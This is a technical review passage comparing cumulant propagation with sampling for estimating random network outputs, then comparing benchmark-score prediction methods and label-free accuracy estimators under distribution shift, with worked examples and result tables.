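*Cumulants* are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. Cumulant propagation tracks the cumulants up to some maximum order K through the network, starting from the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and all other cumulants zero.

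The weighted sums are the easy part because their means and covariances have exact formulas. If the numbers entering a layer have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and W is the layer's weight matrix, the sums have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. Similar formulas exist for the higher orders.

The activation function requires an approximation. At K = 2, the algorithm treats the sums as jointly normal and computes how ReLU changes their means and covariances. It calculates each neuron's new mean and variance from integrals with exact solutions. For each pair of neurons, it multiplies the old covariance by the average slope of the activation function at each of the two neurons. For ReLU, that slope is the probability that the neuron's input is positive.

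Suppose two neurons have inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. After ReLU, each output has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.34. Each input is positive half the time, so the outputs have covariance of about 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, close to the exact value of 0.0258. If a neuron in the next layer takes the first output minus half the second, its input has mean 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 and variance 0.34 + 0.25 × 0.34 − 0.025, or about 0.40. The algorithm repeats the ReLU and weighted-sum steps until it reaches the network's output.

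The slope rule works well for weakly related neurons but badly for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. In the example, it would give 0.25 instead of 0.34. When Wu and colleagues removed the separate treatment of such terms, along with a related correction for odd K, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

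ReLU outputs are far from normal because they are never negative, but each neuron in the next layer adds up n of them with small random weights, and a sum of many weakly related terms is close to normal. The approximation improves as the network gets wider, and raising K corrects more of the remaining deviation. For wide networks the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so doubling the width divides it by 4 at K = 2 and by 16 at K = 4.

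### The theorem

For a network of width n, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². The best version of cumulant propagation stores the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form and needs time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n, apart from constants.

The proof holds the number of layers fixed while the width n grows. It also requires a target error of order 1/n² or smaller, which at width 256 is very roughly one part in 65,000. It covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it with more work. Because the theorem concerns growth rates, it doesn't guarantee an advantage at any particular width.

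### Width and depth decide the winner

Wu and colleagues therefore tested ReLU networks of up to 256 neurons per layer, using 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples to compute the reference answers. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions of cumulant propagation had about 1,000 times less error than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With 4 hidden layers, they had about 10 to 100 times less. With 8 layers, cumulant propagation had more error than sampling once K reached 4.

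A likely reason is that each layer's approximation errors carry over into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Going from 4 layers to 8 would then multiply the error by up to 16 at K = 4, while sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. Where the algorithms do beat sampling, the comparison counts arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that they are often slower than sampling in actual running time, because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

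The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest that ARC runs with the platform AIcrowd, has since tested both approaches on deeper networks. Entrants estimate the average activations of random MLPs within a fixed compute budget. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

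Two entrants' reports illustrate the gap, though neither is peer-reviewed and both had substantial help from language models. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an estimator that tracks a substitute for the third-order cumulants, because tracking them in full would have used 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget. Its error was about four times that of sampling at carefully spaced points with the same amount of arithmetic. The strongest cumulant method described in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), by an entrant called Team Puffi, had 77% less error than the standard algorithm at K = 3 but still 7.94 times the error of a spaced-point rule. The gap would have been smaller against ordinary random points, which had 2.36 times the error of a similar rule in another of Team Puffi's tests. The census also reports that error grows as depth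 to the power 2.69 at K = 3 and 4.13 at K = 4, fairly close to the conjectured 3 and 4.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower (1,024 neurons by 16 layers) and said they wanted to make cumulant methods more competitive. The phase runs until 17 October 2026, so there is no final ranking yet. One entrant, 504aldo, reports in *Everything we tried* that cumulant propagation scores about 200 times better than pure sampling. The contest's score multiplies error by the share of the budget used. 504aldo's report is also AI-assisted and unreviewed.

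| Width × layers | Layers ÷ width | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 2 | 1/128 | Cumulants, by about 1,000 times |
| 256 × 4 | 1/64 | Cumulants, by about 10 to 100 times |
| 256 × 8 | 1/32 | Sampling, against cumulants at K = 4 |
| 256 × 32 | 1/8 | Variations of sampling |
| 1,024 × 16 | 1/64 | Cumulants, by about 200 times (one entrant's figure) |

The rows come from different tests with different rules, and the sampling methods in Phase 1 were much more refined than plain Monte Carlo. Still, the pattern fits the conjecture well. All of these networks have random weights, and changing their shape is enough to reverse the ranking.

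### Rare events

Wu and colleagues also tested the kind of problem that Wu and Hilton studied. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The networks had width 256 and 4 hidden layers, including the threshold layer. Cumulant propagation at K = 3 used about as much arithmetic as Monte Carlo sampling with 5,695 samples.

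An event with probability 1 in 5,695 should appear about once in such a sample. For rarer events, sampling does worse on average than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000, and beat every other method in the test until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

This case favours the method because the event lies in the tail of a nearly normal distribution. From a neuron's mean and variance, with some correction for skew, the algorithm can calculate how often the neuron exceeds 3. The kind of dependence that limited QLD's accuracy is also weak in a wide random network. A language model's rare output may instead depend on a particular combination of tokens, as in Wu and Hilton's spelling-alphabet prompts.

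### What random weights leave out

Cumulant propagation outperforms other methods when small corrections to a normal distribution are enough for an accurate estimate. Normal inputs give it an exact starting point, and independent weights and large width keep the sums in each layer close to normal. Training can disrupt these conditions, and ARC expects that specific higher-order deviations can matter much more in a trained network than at random initialisation.

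For example, let a and b be independent fair coins worth +1 or −1, and let c be their product. Each has mean 0, and every pair has covariance 0, so an algorithm with K = 2 can't distinguish them from three independent coins. If it assumed independence, it would put the chance that all three are +1 at 1/8, but the true chance is 1/4, because c is +1 whenever a and b both are. The third-order cumulant of a, b and c captures this dependence. Similarly, a network trained to detect some combination of four or five features could depend on fourth- or fifth-order cumulants. At width 256, the full table of fourth-order cumulants has about 4.3 billion entries, so tracking every cumulant quickly becomes impractical, and the algorithm would need a way to select the entries that matter.

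Random weights therefore also omit structure, this time from the networks rather than the inputs, because independent random draws will practically never produce a trained network. Sampling doesn't have this problem, since its error formula doesn't depend on where the weights came from.

With real inputs, an evaluator usually has examples but no formula for their distribution, so the starting cumulants are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues list learned networks and empirical input data among the open problems.

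### Evidence from networks that have learned something

Because the estimate of the average loss is differentiable, gradient descent can use it in place of a loss measured on samples. In the paper's one training experiment, Wu and colleagues used this method to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. It worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of arithmetic per step. They suggest that the lower efficiency may be because the method's guarantees hold only for random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns. The small widths may also explain it, since the algorithm does poorly on narrow networks even before training.

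ARC's *AlgZoo* studies fully trained but tiny networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC tried to calculate their accuracy by analysing their weights, mostly by hand. For a network with 10 parameters, a handful of operations gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of runs to measure by sampling. For one with 32 parameters, the analysis roughly matched sampling. For one with 432, ARC has no competitive estimate and would consider finding one a major research breakthrough.

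These results suggest that trained networks are hard for methods based on weights, but they don't isolate the effect of training. The three networks have only 2, 4 and 16 hidden neurons, and the method used to analyze them differs from the algorithm that won on random MLPs. A more direct test would compare cumulant propagation with sampling on one wide network at several points during training. None of these sources reports such a test.

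### Can calculation always match sampling?

ARC thinks that trained networks call for a better algorithm but pose no obstacle in principle. *Competing with sampling* proposes the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling in about the same computing time, provided it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network's structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's parameters and needn't make sense to a human. The estimator must be *mechanistic*, meaning it deduces the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture isn't fully precise.

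The conjecture as first stated had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The argument for the conjecture is that a regularity too large to be chance must have a cause, and an estimator can use that cause if it is known. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. An estimator that uses the independence can measure each condition with about a million runs and multiply the results. But this example shows only how useful an explanation can be once someone has it. ARC also proposes a stronger version of the conjecture, in which finding the explanation takes no longer than training the network, and that version matters more in practice.

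The evidence so far is mostly about random networks. ARC's conjecture also has an average-case form, which requires only that a method match sampling on average over random instances of an architecture. The theorem supports this form for wide MLPs of fixed depth. Even for random networks, Wu and colleagues don't know whether any such method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or on narrow networks when the required error is very small.

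For trained networks, ARC proposes an approach based on "structure versus randomness", a phrase from the mathematician Terence Tao. The estimator would split the weights into a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, and a random part, which cumulant propagation could handle much as it does now. ARC suggests building a description of the structured part during training, with a small update after each step, and compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The description might be a compressed version of the weights. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that is hard to reverse. The estimator might then need a compressed version of the scrambled result instead.

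## Predicting benchmark scores when the new models are stronger

Wu and Hilton's inputs and ARC's random networks were artificial. A ranking of methods can also change when all the data are real, if the test leaves out the kind of model that evaluators want to measure. This has happened in *benchmark prediction*, where evaluators run a new model on a few of a benchmark's questions and use earlier models' results to infer its full score.

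Predicting benchmark scores is meant to save money. Evaluating one model with 176 billion parameters on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, took 4,200 hours of GPU time. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who cite that figure in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared eleven prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. The methods that did best when the new models resembled the earlier ones did far worse than plain random sampling when the new models were stronger.

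The records are a table of which questions each old model answered correctly. Benchmark prediction still requires an evaluator to grade the new model's answers to the chosen questions, unlike methods that estimate accuracy without any labels.

### Ways of using the old records

*Random sampling* picks questions at random and reports the share that the new model got right, without using the records. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a sample of 50 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many questions. The other methods are meant to give a smaller error with the same number of questions.

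The *anchor points* method (Vivek et al., 2024) groups questions that the old models tended to get right or wrong together. The evaluator runs the new model on one question from each group and weights each answer by the size of its group. A second version uses regression to predict the new model's answers to the remaining questions.

*Item response theory* (IRT) describes every model and every question with a few numbers. In the two-parameter version, which uses two numbers for each question, the chance of a correct answer is

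Pr(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(β − αθ))

where θ is the model's ability, β is higher for harder questions, and α controls how much ability matters. If α = 1 and β = 2, a model with ability 2 has a 50% chance of answering correctly and a model with ability 3 has a 73% chance. The method P-IRT estimates α and β for each question from the old records, estimates θ from the new model's answers to the chosen questions, and uses the formula to fill in the rest. GP-IRT takes a weighted average of this estimate and an anchor-points estimate.

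P-IRT and GP-IRT come from *tinyBenchmarks*, a 2024 paper by Maia Polo and colleagues that later papers routinely use as a baseline. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) says tinyBenchmarks could predict a score to within 2% from 100 questions. It relied on the full records of 319 models. According to *Scales++* (2025), which proposes a method that needs no such records, tinyBenchmarks' core assumption is that past models' patterns of failure predict those of future models.

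Zhang and colleagues added six methods not previously applied to this problem. Random-Sampling-Learn picks questions at random and fits a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Each old model is one data point, with its results on the sampled questions as the inputs and its full score as the output. Random-Search-Learn repeats this for 10,000 random sets of questions and keeps the set that does best in cross-validation. Lasso and Double-Optimize choose the questions and fit the linear weights at the same time, and PCA fills in missing answers by assuming that a few underlying abilities explain all the models' results.

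The sixth method, *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), adapts a technique that statisticians developed for missing data. It starts from the random-sampling estimate and corrects for the luck of the draw. For each new model, it fits a ridge regression to that model's own graded answers, using the old models' results on a question to predict the new model's result on it. The regression can then make a prediction for every question in the benchmark. With n questions sampled out of N, the estimate is

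s(sample) + (N − n)/N × [g(rest) − g(sample)]

Here s(sample) is the new model's actual average on the sampled questions, and g(sample) and g(rest) are its predicted averages on the sampled and remaining questions. If g(rest) is higher than g(sample), the sample was probably harder than the benchmark as a whole, and the formula raises the estimate.

For example, a benchmark might have 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. The old models answer varying shares of the easy questions and none of the hard ones. A new model answers all the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, so its full score is 90%. A random sample of 50 questions happens to contain 20 easy ones and 30 hard ones. The new model gets 20 + 24 = 44 right, so its score estimated from the random sample is 88%.

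The old records separate the easy questions from the hard ones, so AIPW's regression can learn that the new model always succeeds on easy ones and succeeds on hard ones 80% of the time. It predicts an average of 0.88 on the sample and 0.901 on the other 950 questions, of which 480 are easy and 470 are hard. The estimate is 0.88 + 0.95 × (0.901 − 0.88) = 0.90, which is correct.

### How the order changed

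Zhang and colleagues used between 83 and 448 models per benchmark, on benchmarks that included mathematics problems, medical exam questions, legal reasoning and ImageNet. Each method could use a new model's results on 50 questions to predict its score on the full benchmark. A method's error was the average gap between the predicted and actual scores. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

For *interpolation*, a random 75% of the models were the old ones and the other 25% were the new ones. This is how earlier papers had tested such methods. For *extrapolation*, the old models were the weakest 50% on the benchmark and the new models were the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points and the change in error relative to random sampling.

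| Method | Error, same pool | Change | Error, stronger models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-Search-Learn | 2.7 | −42.1% | 12.8 | +185.5% |
| Random-Sampling-Learn | 2.9 | −37.2% | 13.6 | +203.3% |
| Double-Optimize | 3.0 | −36.1% | 8.2 | +86.0% |
| AIPW | 3.3 | −30.4% | 4.0 | −12.6% |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | −29.9% | 4.7 | +5.1% |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | −25.0% | 5.1 | +16.1% |
| Lasso | 3.6 | −22.0% | 16.6 | +280.8% |
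| PCA | 3.7 | −21.4% | 14.9 | +225.3% |
| Anchor points, regression | 3.6 | −21.1% | 13.4 | +211.2% |
| Random sampling | 4.8 | – | 4.6 | – |
| Anchor points, weighted | 4.9 | +4.4% | 5.6 | +22.4% |

(Zhang and colleagues averaged the percentage changes over the 19 benchmarks, so they don't exactly match the ratios of the average errors.)

When old and new models came from the same pool, nine of the ten other methods beat random sampling by more than 20%. Choosing the questions carefully added little, since Random-Sampling-Learn, which uses a random set, did better than GP-IRT. When the new models were stronger than the old ones, only AIPW beat random sampling on average, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Random-Search-Learn did worse than random sampling on all 19.

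The order of the methods in one test doesn't predict their order in the other. If we rank all eleven by their change relative to random sampling, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.01 and a Kendall correlation of −0.02. Random sampling's error barely changed, so the stronger models weren't harder to measure in general. The order changed because of how the methods interact with the models.

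This is a problem of narrow coverage. The random split included strong new models, but it nearly always put models of similar strength among the old ones. Zhang and colleagues found the missing cases in the existing data by dividing the models differently.

On models from the same pool, Random-Search-Learn's average error is 0.6 points lower than AIPW's, but on stronger models it is 8.8 points higher. In a mixture of the two kinds, AIPW would therefore have the lower average error once stronger models made up more than about 6% of the new models.

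### Why regression on old models fails

In the example with 500 easy and 500 hard questions, every old model failed all the hard ones, so its full score is half the share of easy questions it got right. Random-Sampling-Learn would give the hard questions no weight, because they don't help a regression tell the old models apart. The new model got all 20 of the sampled easy questions and 24 of the sampled hard ones right, but the regression would use only the easy ones and predict a score of about 50%, which is 40 points too low.

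When Zhang and colleagues raised the sample from 50 questions to 200, Random-Sampling-Learn's average error on stronger models fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points. Most of that error is bias, which more questions can't remove. Random sampling's error fell from 4.6 to 2.0 points because it is noise, which averages out as the sample grows.

Random-Sampling-Learn applies a pattern learned from old models to a new one, and a much stronger model may not fit that pattern. AIPW avoids this problem by learning a pattern from the new model's results on the sampled questions and applying it to the remaining ones. Because the sample is random, the two sets of questions are alike on average, however strong the model is.

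AIPW can lose its advantage if the predictor is bad. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that, with a fixed predictor, poor predictions make AIPW less precise but don't bias it. Zhang and colleagues fit the predictor to the same answers they use in the formula, which could produce some bias in a small sample, but the bias disappears as the sample grows. They give the possible reduction in variance as ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual results. With 50 questions out of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by about 24% and the typical error by about 13%.

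The other methods also differ in how much they rely on patterns among old models. The six whose error increased most all use linear patterns fitted to the old records to convert the new model's answers into a score. Weighted anchor points only averages the new model's answers, and P-IRT can assign the new model a higher ability than any old model had. This may be why those two methods and GP-IRT, which combines them, lost to random sampling by much less.

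### Similarity and sample size

To study the cause more directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how similar each new model was to the old ones, using how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Two models that are each right on 80% of questions would agree on 68% of them by chance, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5.

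They averaged this similarity over all the old models and compared it with each method's error, after adjusting for very high and very low scores being easier to estimate. For almost every method except random sampling, errors tended to be larger on less similar models. For Random-Sampling-Learn, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. A correlation of −0.2 is weak on its own, but the direction was consistent.

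AIPW's errors were also larger when the new model was less similar to the old ones, because old models that behave differently predict its scores poorly. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images had a lower average error than random sampling with 100, but a higher error for the least similar models. On stronger models, AIPW's advantage over random sampling fell from 12.6% with 50 questions to 2.3% with 200, although it remains larger on benchmarks with many thousands of questions.

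Zhang and colleagues recommend AIPW but note that an evaluator could simply ask more questions. They say random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method, even when the models come from the same pool. Their averages support this for stronger models, where random sampling with 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 had 4.0. But for models from the same pool, Random-Search-Learn with 50 questions had a lower average error (2.7 points) than random sampling with 100 (3.3 points).

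### A second group finds the same reversal

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) proposes a method called mRMR++ and tests it on some of the same data. The method chooses questions whose results are informative about the full score without duplicating each other, then predicts the score with a regression that can also account for pairs of questions. In the tests, each method had the records of 30 old models and the new model's answers to 10% of the questions.

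They tested new models from the same pool as the old ones, from a family (such as Qwen or Llama) with no members among the old models, and from the strongest 30% when the old models came from the weakest 50%. The table gives root-mean-square errors, weighted across benchmarks. The test on unfamiliar families used six benchmarks, and the other two tests used seven.

| Method | Same pool | Unfamiliar family | Stronger models |
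|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.93 | 1.92 | 11.36 |
| GP-IRT | 2.35 | 2.61 | 4.28 |
| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.06 | 3.57 |
| Random sampling | 3.54 | 3.34 | 3.82 |
| Weighted anchor points | 4.88 | 5.43 | 11.69 |

These five methods kept the same order when the new models came from a new family, but when the new models were stronger, mRMR++ fell from first place to fourth. AIPW came first and random sampling second, though their confidence intervals overlap. mRMR++ also did poorly without a gap in strength between the old and new models. When the old models came from the weakest 70% and the new ones started immediately above them, its error was 8.58, compared with 3.52 for AIPW.

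The reversal also appeared when Bowyer and colleagues scored each method by how well its predictions ranked the new models. When the new models came from the same pool, Kendall's coefficient was 0.84 for mRMR++ and 0.77 for both AIPW and random sampling. When the new models were stronger, it dropped to 0.51 for mRMR++ but remained at 0.77 for AIPW and was 0.76 for random sampling.

Weighted anchor points did much worse on stronger models here than in Zhang and colleagues' test. This may be because the 30 weak models all failed many of the same hard questions, giving those questions identical records. The method can't distinguish these questions, so a few of them may stand in for a large part of the benchmark.

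Bowyer and colleagues accept that AIPW is the better choice for stronger models, but they designed mRMR++ for other uses, such as following a model during training or comparing variants of a model that isn't at the frontier. For those uses, the same-pool test may be the realistic one if the old models cover the range of scores the new ones will reach. They advise against using their question sets on models much better or much worse than the old ones.

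### Whether the 2026 proposals answer the criticism

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced *BestRand*, which did well when tested on stronger models. The method is based on the observation that most random samples give small errors but a few give large ones. Models tend to fail the same questions, so a sample that is too easy for one model is usually too easy for the others, and testing more models doesn't average out the error.

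BestRand is designed to avoid the unlucky samples. It runs five old models on a random pool of questions, typically four times as large as the final sample. It then draws 128 candidate samples from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The new model answers only the questions in that sample, and its plain average on them is its estimated score. In the example above, BestRand would favour a sample with about 25 easy and 25 hard questions, on which the new model would score about 90%.

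BestRand uses the old models only to choose the questions, so it has no fitted relation that could fail on a stronger model. When Ling and colleagues built the samples with low-scoring models and tested them on high-scoring ones, BestRand's average error was 1.74 points, compared with 2.02 for random sampling, 2.46 for tinyBenchmarks and 5.63 for anchor points. The four methods ranked in the same order when older models were used to predict newer ones.

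BestRand therefore beats random sampling on stronger models, by about 14% in this test. It is less clear whether BestRand beats AIPW, because Ling and colleagues' results for stronger models don't include AIPW. Their main experiments also gave every method records from only five old models, which puts methods such as tinyBenchmarks at a disadvantage. When they supplied records from hundreds or thousands of old models, the best of the fitted methods matched BestRand. *BayesAME* (2026) reports that a Bayesian extension of AIPW matches or outperforms the original on the benchmarks GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

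*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents BenchPress, a method that predicts a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23.3% of the possible combinations. BenchPress describes each model and each benchmark with two numbers and uses them to predict the missing scores. Its median error on scores they had hidden was 4.6 points.

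Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release and five known scores for the new model. The median error was 4.83 points, only slightly higher than in their earlier test. This is a realistic test of prediction over time, but a newer model isn't always stronger than the earlier ones, and the median doesn't show how large the worst errors were. Predictions were more reliable when the data included similar models and recent ones, so BenchPress also seems to depend on how similar the new model is to those in the data. Its error isn't comparable with those of the other methods, because it starts from complete benchmark scores instead of answers to individual questions.

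Helm and colleagues predict scores from the text of models' answers. They convert the answers into numerical representations, place models that answer similarly close together on a map, and predict a new model's score from the scores of the old models around it. Their test leaves out one model family at a time. With 16 questions from a legal benchmark, the map-based method had an average error of 5.1 points, compared with 9.6 for random sampling and 8.0 for IRT. But which method is most accurate can depend on the number of questions. With 64 questions from a mathematics benchmark, the map-based method had an error of 7.0 points and random sampling had 3.9.

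Leaving out a model family tests the method on unfamiliar models, but not necessarily on stronger ones, and in Bowyer and colleagues' experiments only stronger models changed the ranking of methods. Helm and colleagues prove that their approach beats random sampling once there are enough old models, but the proof assumes that old and new models come from the same distribution, so that every new model will have close neighbours. The proof covers the simplest version of the method, which gives the new model the score of its nearest neighbour on the map. This prediction can't exceed the best old score, so it will always be too low for a model that sets a new record.

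## Estimating accuracy without labels under artificial and natural shifts

Sometimes an evaluator can't grade even the few answers that benchmark prediction requires. For example, a hospital that adopts an X-ray classifier built elsewhere has plenty of its own images but may have no confirmed diagnoses to check the classifier against. *Label-free accuracy estimation* means estimating how often a classifier is right on new, unlabeled data.

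A *shift* is the difference between the original data and the new data. In an artificial shift, a program blurs labelled images or adds noise to them. A natural shift comes from how people collected the data, for example when the new images are sketches instead of photographs. Several comparisons of estimation methods rely heavily on artificial shifts.

### How the methods work

A classifier gives each class a probability and predicts the class with the highest one. That highest probability is its *confidence*. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence, which works if confidence matches accuracy, so that the classifier is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, for example. Neural networks are often more confident than they are accurate, especially on shifted data.

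*Difference of confidences* (DoC) corrects for this with a validation set, which is labelled data from the original source:

DoC = validation accuracy − (average confidence on validation data − average confidence on new data)

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) uses the validation set to choose a threshold t, such that the share of validation examples with confidence above t equals the validation accuracy. The estimate is then the share of new examples with confidence above t:

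ATC = (number of new examples with confidence above t) / n

Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten validation examples right, and its confidences on the ten are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.78, 0.54 and 0.50. Eight of these exceed a threshold of 0.75, though they needn't be the eight it got right. On ten new examples, the confidences are 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.45. Six exceed 0.75, so ATC estimates 60% accuracy. The average confidence fell from 0.82 to 0.77, so DoC estimates 0.80 − 0.05 = 75%. Average confidence alone gives an estimate of 77%.

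The *nuclear norm* method also considers how the predictions are spread over the classes. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) proposed it for this task. It puts the probabilities into a matrix P with a row for each of the n examples and a column for each of the k classes, then adds up the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along perpendicular directions. Dividing by the largest possible total gives a score of at most 1:

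score = ‖P‖\* / √(min(n, k) × n)

With ten examples and two classes, a classifier that is certain every time and predicts each class five times has singular values √5 and √5 and a score of 1. If it is certain but always predicts the same class, its only nonzero singular value is √10 and its score is 0.71. If it gives both classes 50% every time, its score is 0.5. To convert the score into an accuracy estimate, an evaluator must fit a line to the scores and accuracies on datasets where accuracy is known, often corrupted copies of labelled images.

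### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced ATC in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* and proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Even with complete knowledge of the original data and the new inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only under an assumption that fixes how labels depend on inputs in the new data.

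For example, a classifier might predict flu for exactly those patients who cough. At one clinic, half the patients have flu, and 90% of patients with flu and 30% of the others cough, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. At a second clinic, 84% of patients cough, and nobody knows who has flu.

One possibility is *label shift*, where the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. In that case 90% of the patients at the second clinic must have flu, and the classifier's accuracy is 88%. Another is *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but each input is as likely as before to belong to each class. In that case the chance of flu is still 75% for a patient with a cough and 12.5% for a patient without one, and the accuracy is 77%. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so no method can estimate the accuracy correctly in both.

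*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most work on performance estimation still makes strong assumptions about where the distribution shift comes from. The ranking of estimation methods therefore depends partly on which assumptions hold in the test data.

### Two earlier comparisons

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed DoC and found that the ranking of methods changed clearly between artificial and natural shifts. Using twelve image classifiers, they fitted a regression for each method on one group of artificial corruptions, then tested it on other corruptions and on natural shifts. On the other corruptions, DoC was almost level with a method based on Fréchet distance, which measures how far the network's internal features have moved. Their average errors were 3.9 and 3.8 percentage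 points. On natural shifts, DoC's error was 5.0 points and the Fréchet method's was 11.3, worse than the roughly 9 points for plain average confidence. A method that trains a second classifier to tell old images from new ones had an error of 4.2 points on the other corruptions and 20.7 on natural shifts.

For the nine methods with results on both groups, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.30. The choice of fitting data also mattered. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the regressions on natural shifts and tested them on corruptions, the Fréchet method had a lower error than DoC.

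The ranking of methods was much more stable in Garg and colleagues' results. They compared six methods under both artificial and natural shifts. After they recalibrated the classifiers' confidences, the ranking was the same under both kinds of shift on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on a 200-class version of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.77, and two versions of ATC took the first two places under both kinds of shift. In these tests, the methods used only the classifiers' predictions and labelled data from the original source. None used a regression fitted to corruptions, which probably explains much of the difference from the 2021 results.

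### The order under artificial and natural shifts

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods for estimating a fixed classifier's accuracy on many datasets and for ranking many classifiers by accuracy on a single dataset.

For the first task, they relied mainly on artificial corruptions. ImageNet-C has 95 datasets, one for each of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and changes of contrast, at each of five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how well a straight line fits the relationship between each method's score and the true accuracy. On ImageNet-C, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.981 over five classifiers, compared with 0.874 for DoC and 0.859 for ATC. On CIFAR-10, the nuclear norm averaged 0.992 over three classifiers, compared with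 0.902 for both ATC and DoC.

The ranking of methods can change between two kinds of artificial corruption. ATC ranked ninth of the twelve methods on ImageNet-C but first on ImageNet-3D, which uses depth information to produce more realistic blur, fog and lighting. One classifier, ConvNeXt, accounts for most of this change. ATC's R² for ConvNeXt was 0.409 on ImageNet-C and 0.982 on ImageNet-3D. Its R² for the other four classifiers was above 0.95 on both datasets.

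For the first task, results on natural shifts appear only in plots. There, the nuclear norm's scores for natural datasets lie close to the line fitted on corrupted images. For the classifier DenseNet, the ATC and DoC scores deviate from their lines on sketches and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs collected to control for common biases.

The second task has separate figures for each dataset, which allows a direct comparison. Deng and colleagues collected 180 ImageNet classifiers and 90 vision-language models, and measured the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. The artificial dataset was ImageNet with severe blur. The natural figures in the table below average four datasets: ImageNet-V2 (the replication by Recht and colleagues), ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-Rendition (paintings, cartoons and similar images) and ObjectNet. They exclude a fifth natural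 dataset, ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because classifiers get them wrong. For CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues used 65 models, one dataset with severe noise and three natural datasets.

The table gives each method's correlation on the artificial dataset and its average correlation over the natural ones, with its rank in parentheses. "Spread" means how evenly the predictions cover the classes.

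| Method | Based on | ImageNet, blur | ImageNet, natural | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | confidence | 0.94 (5) | 0.97 (1) | 0.22 (9) | 0.98 (1) |
| DoC | confidence | 0.92 (6=) | 0.96 (2) | 0.23 (8) | 0.93 (2) |
| Nuclear norm | both | 0.96 (2=) | 0.95 (3) | 0.94 (3) | 0.83 (6) |
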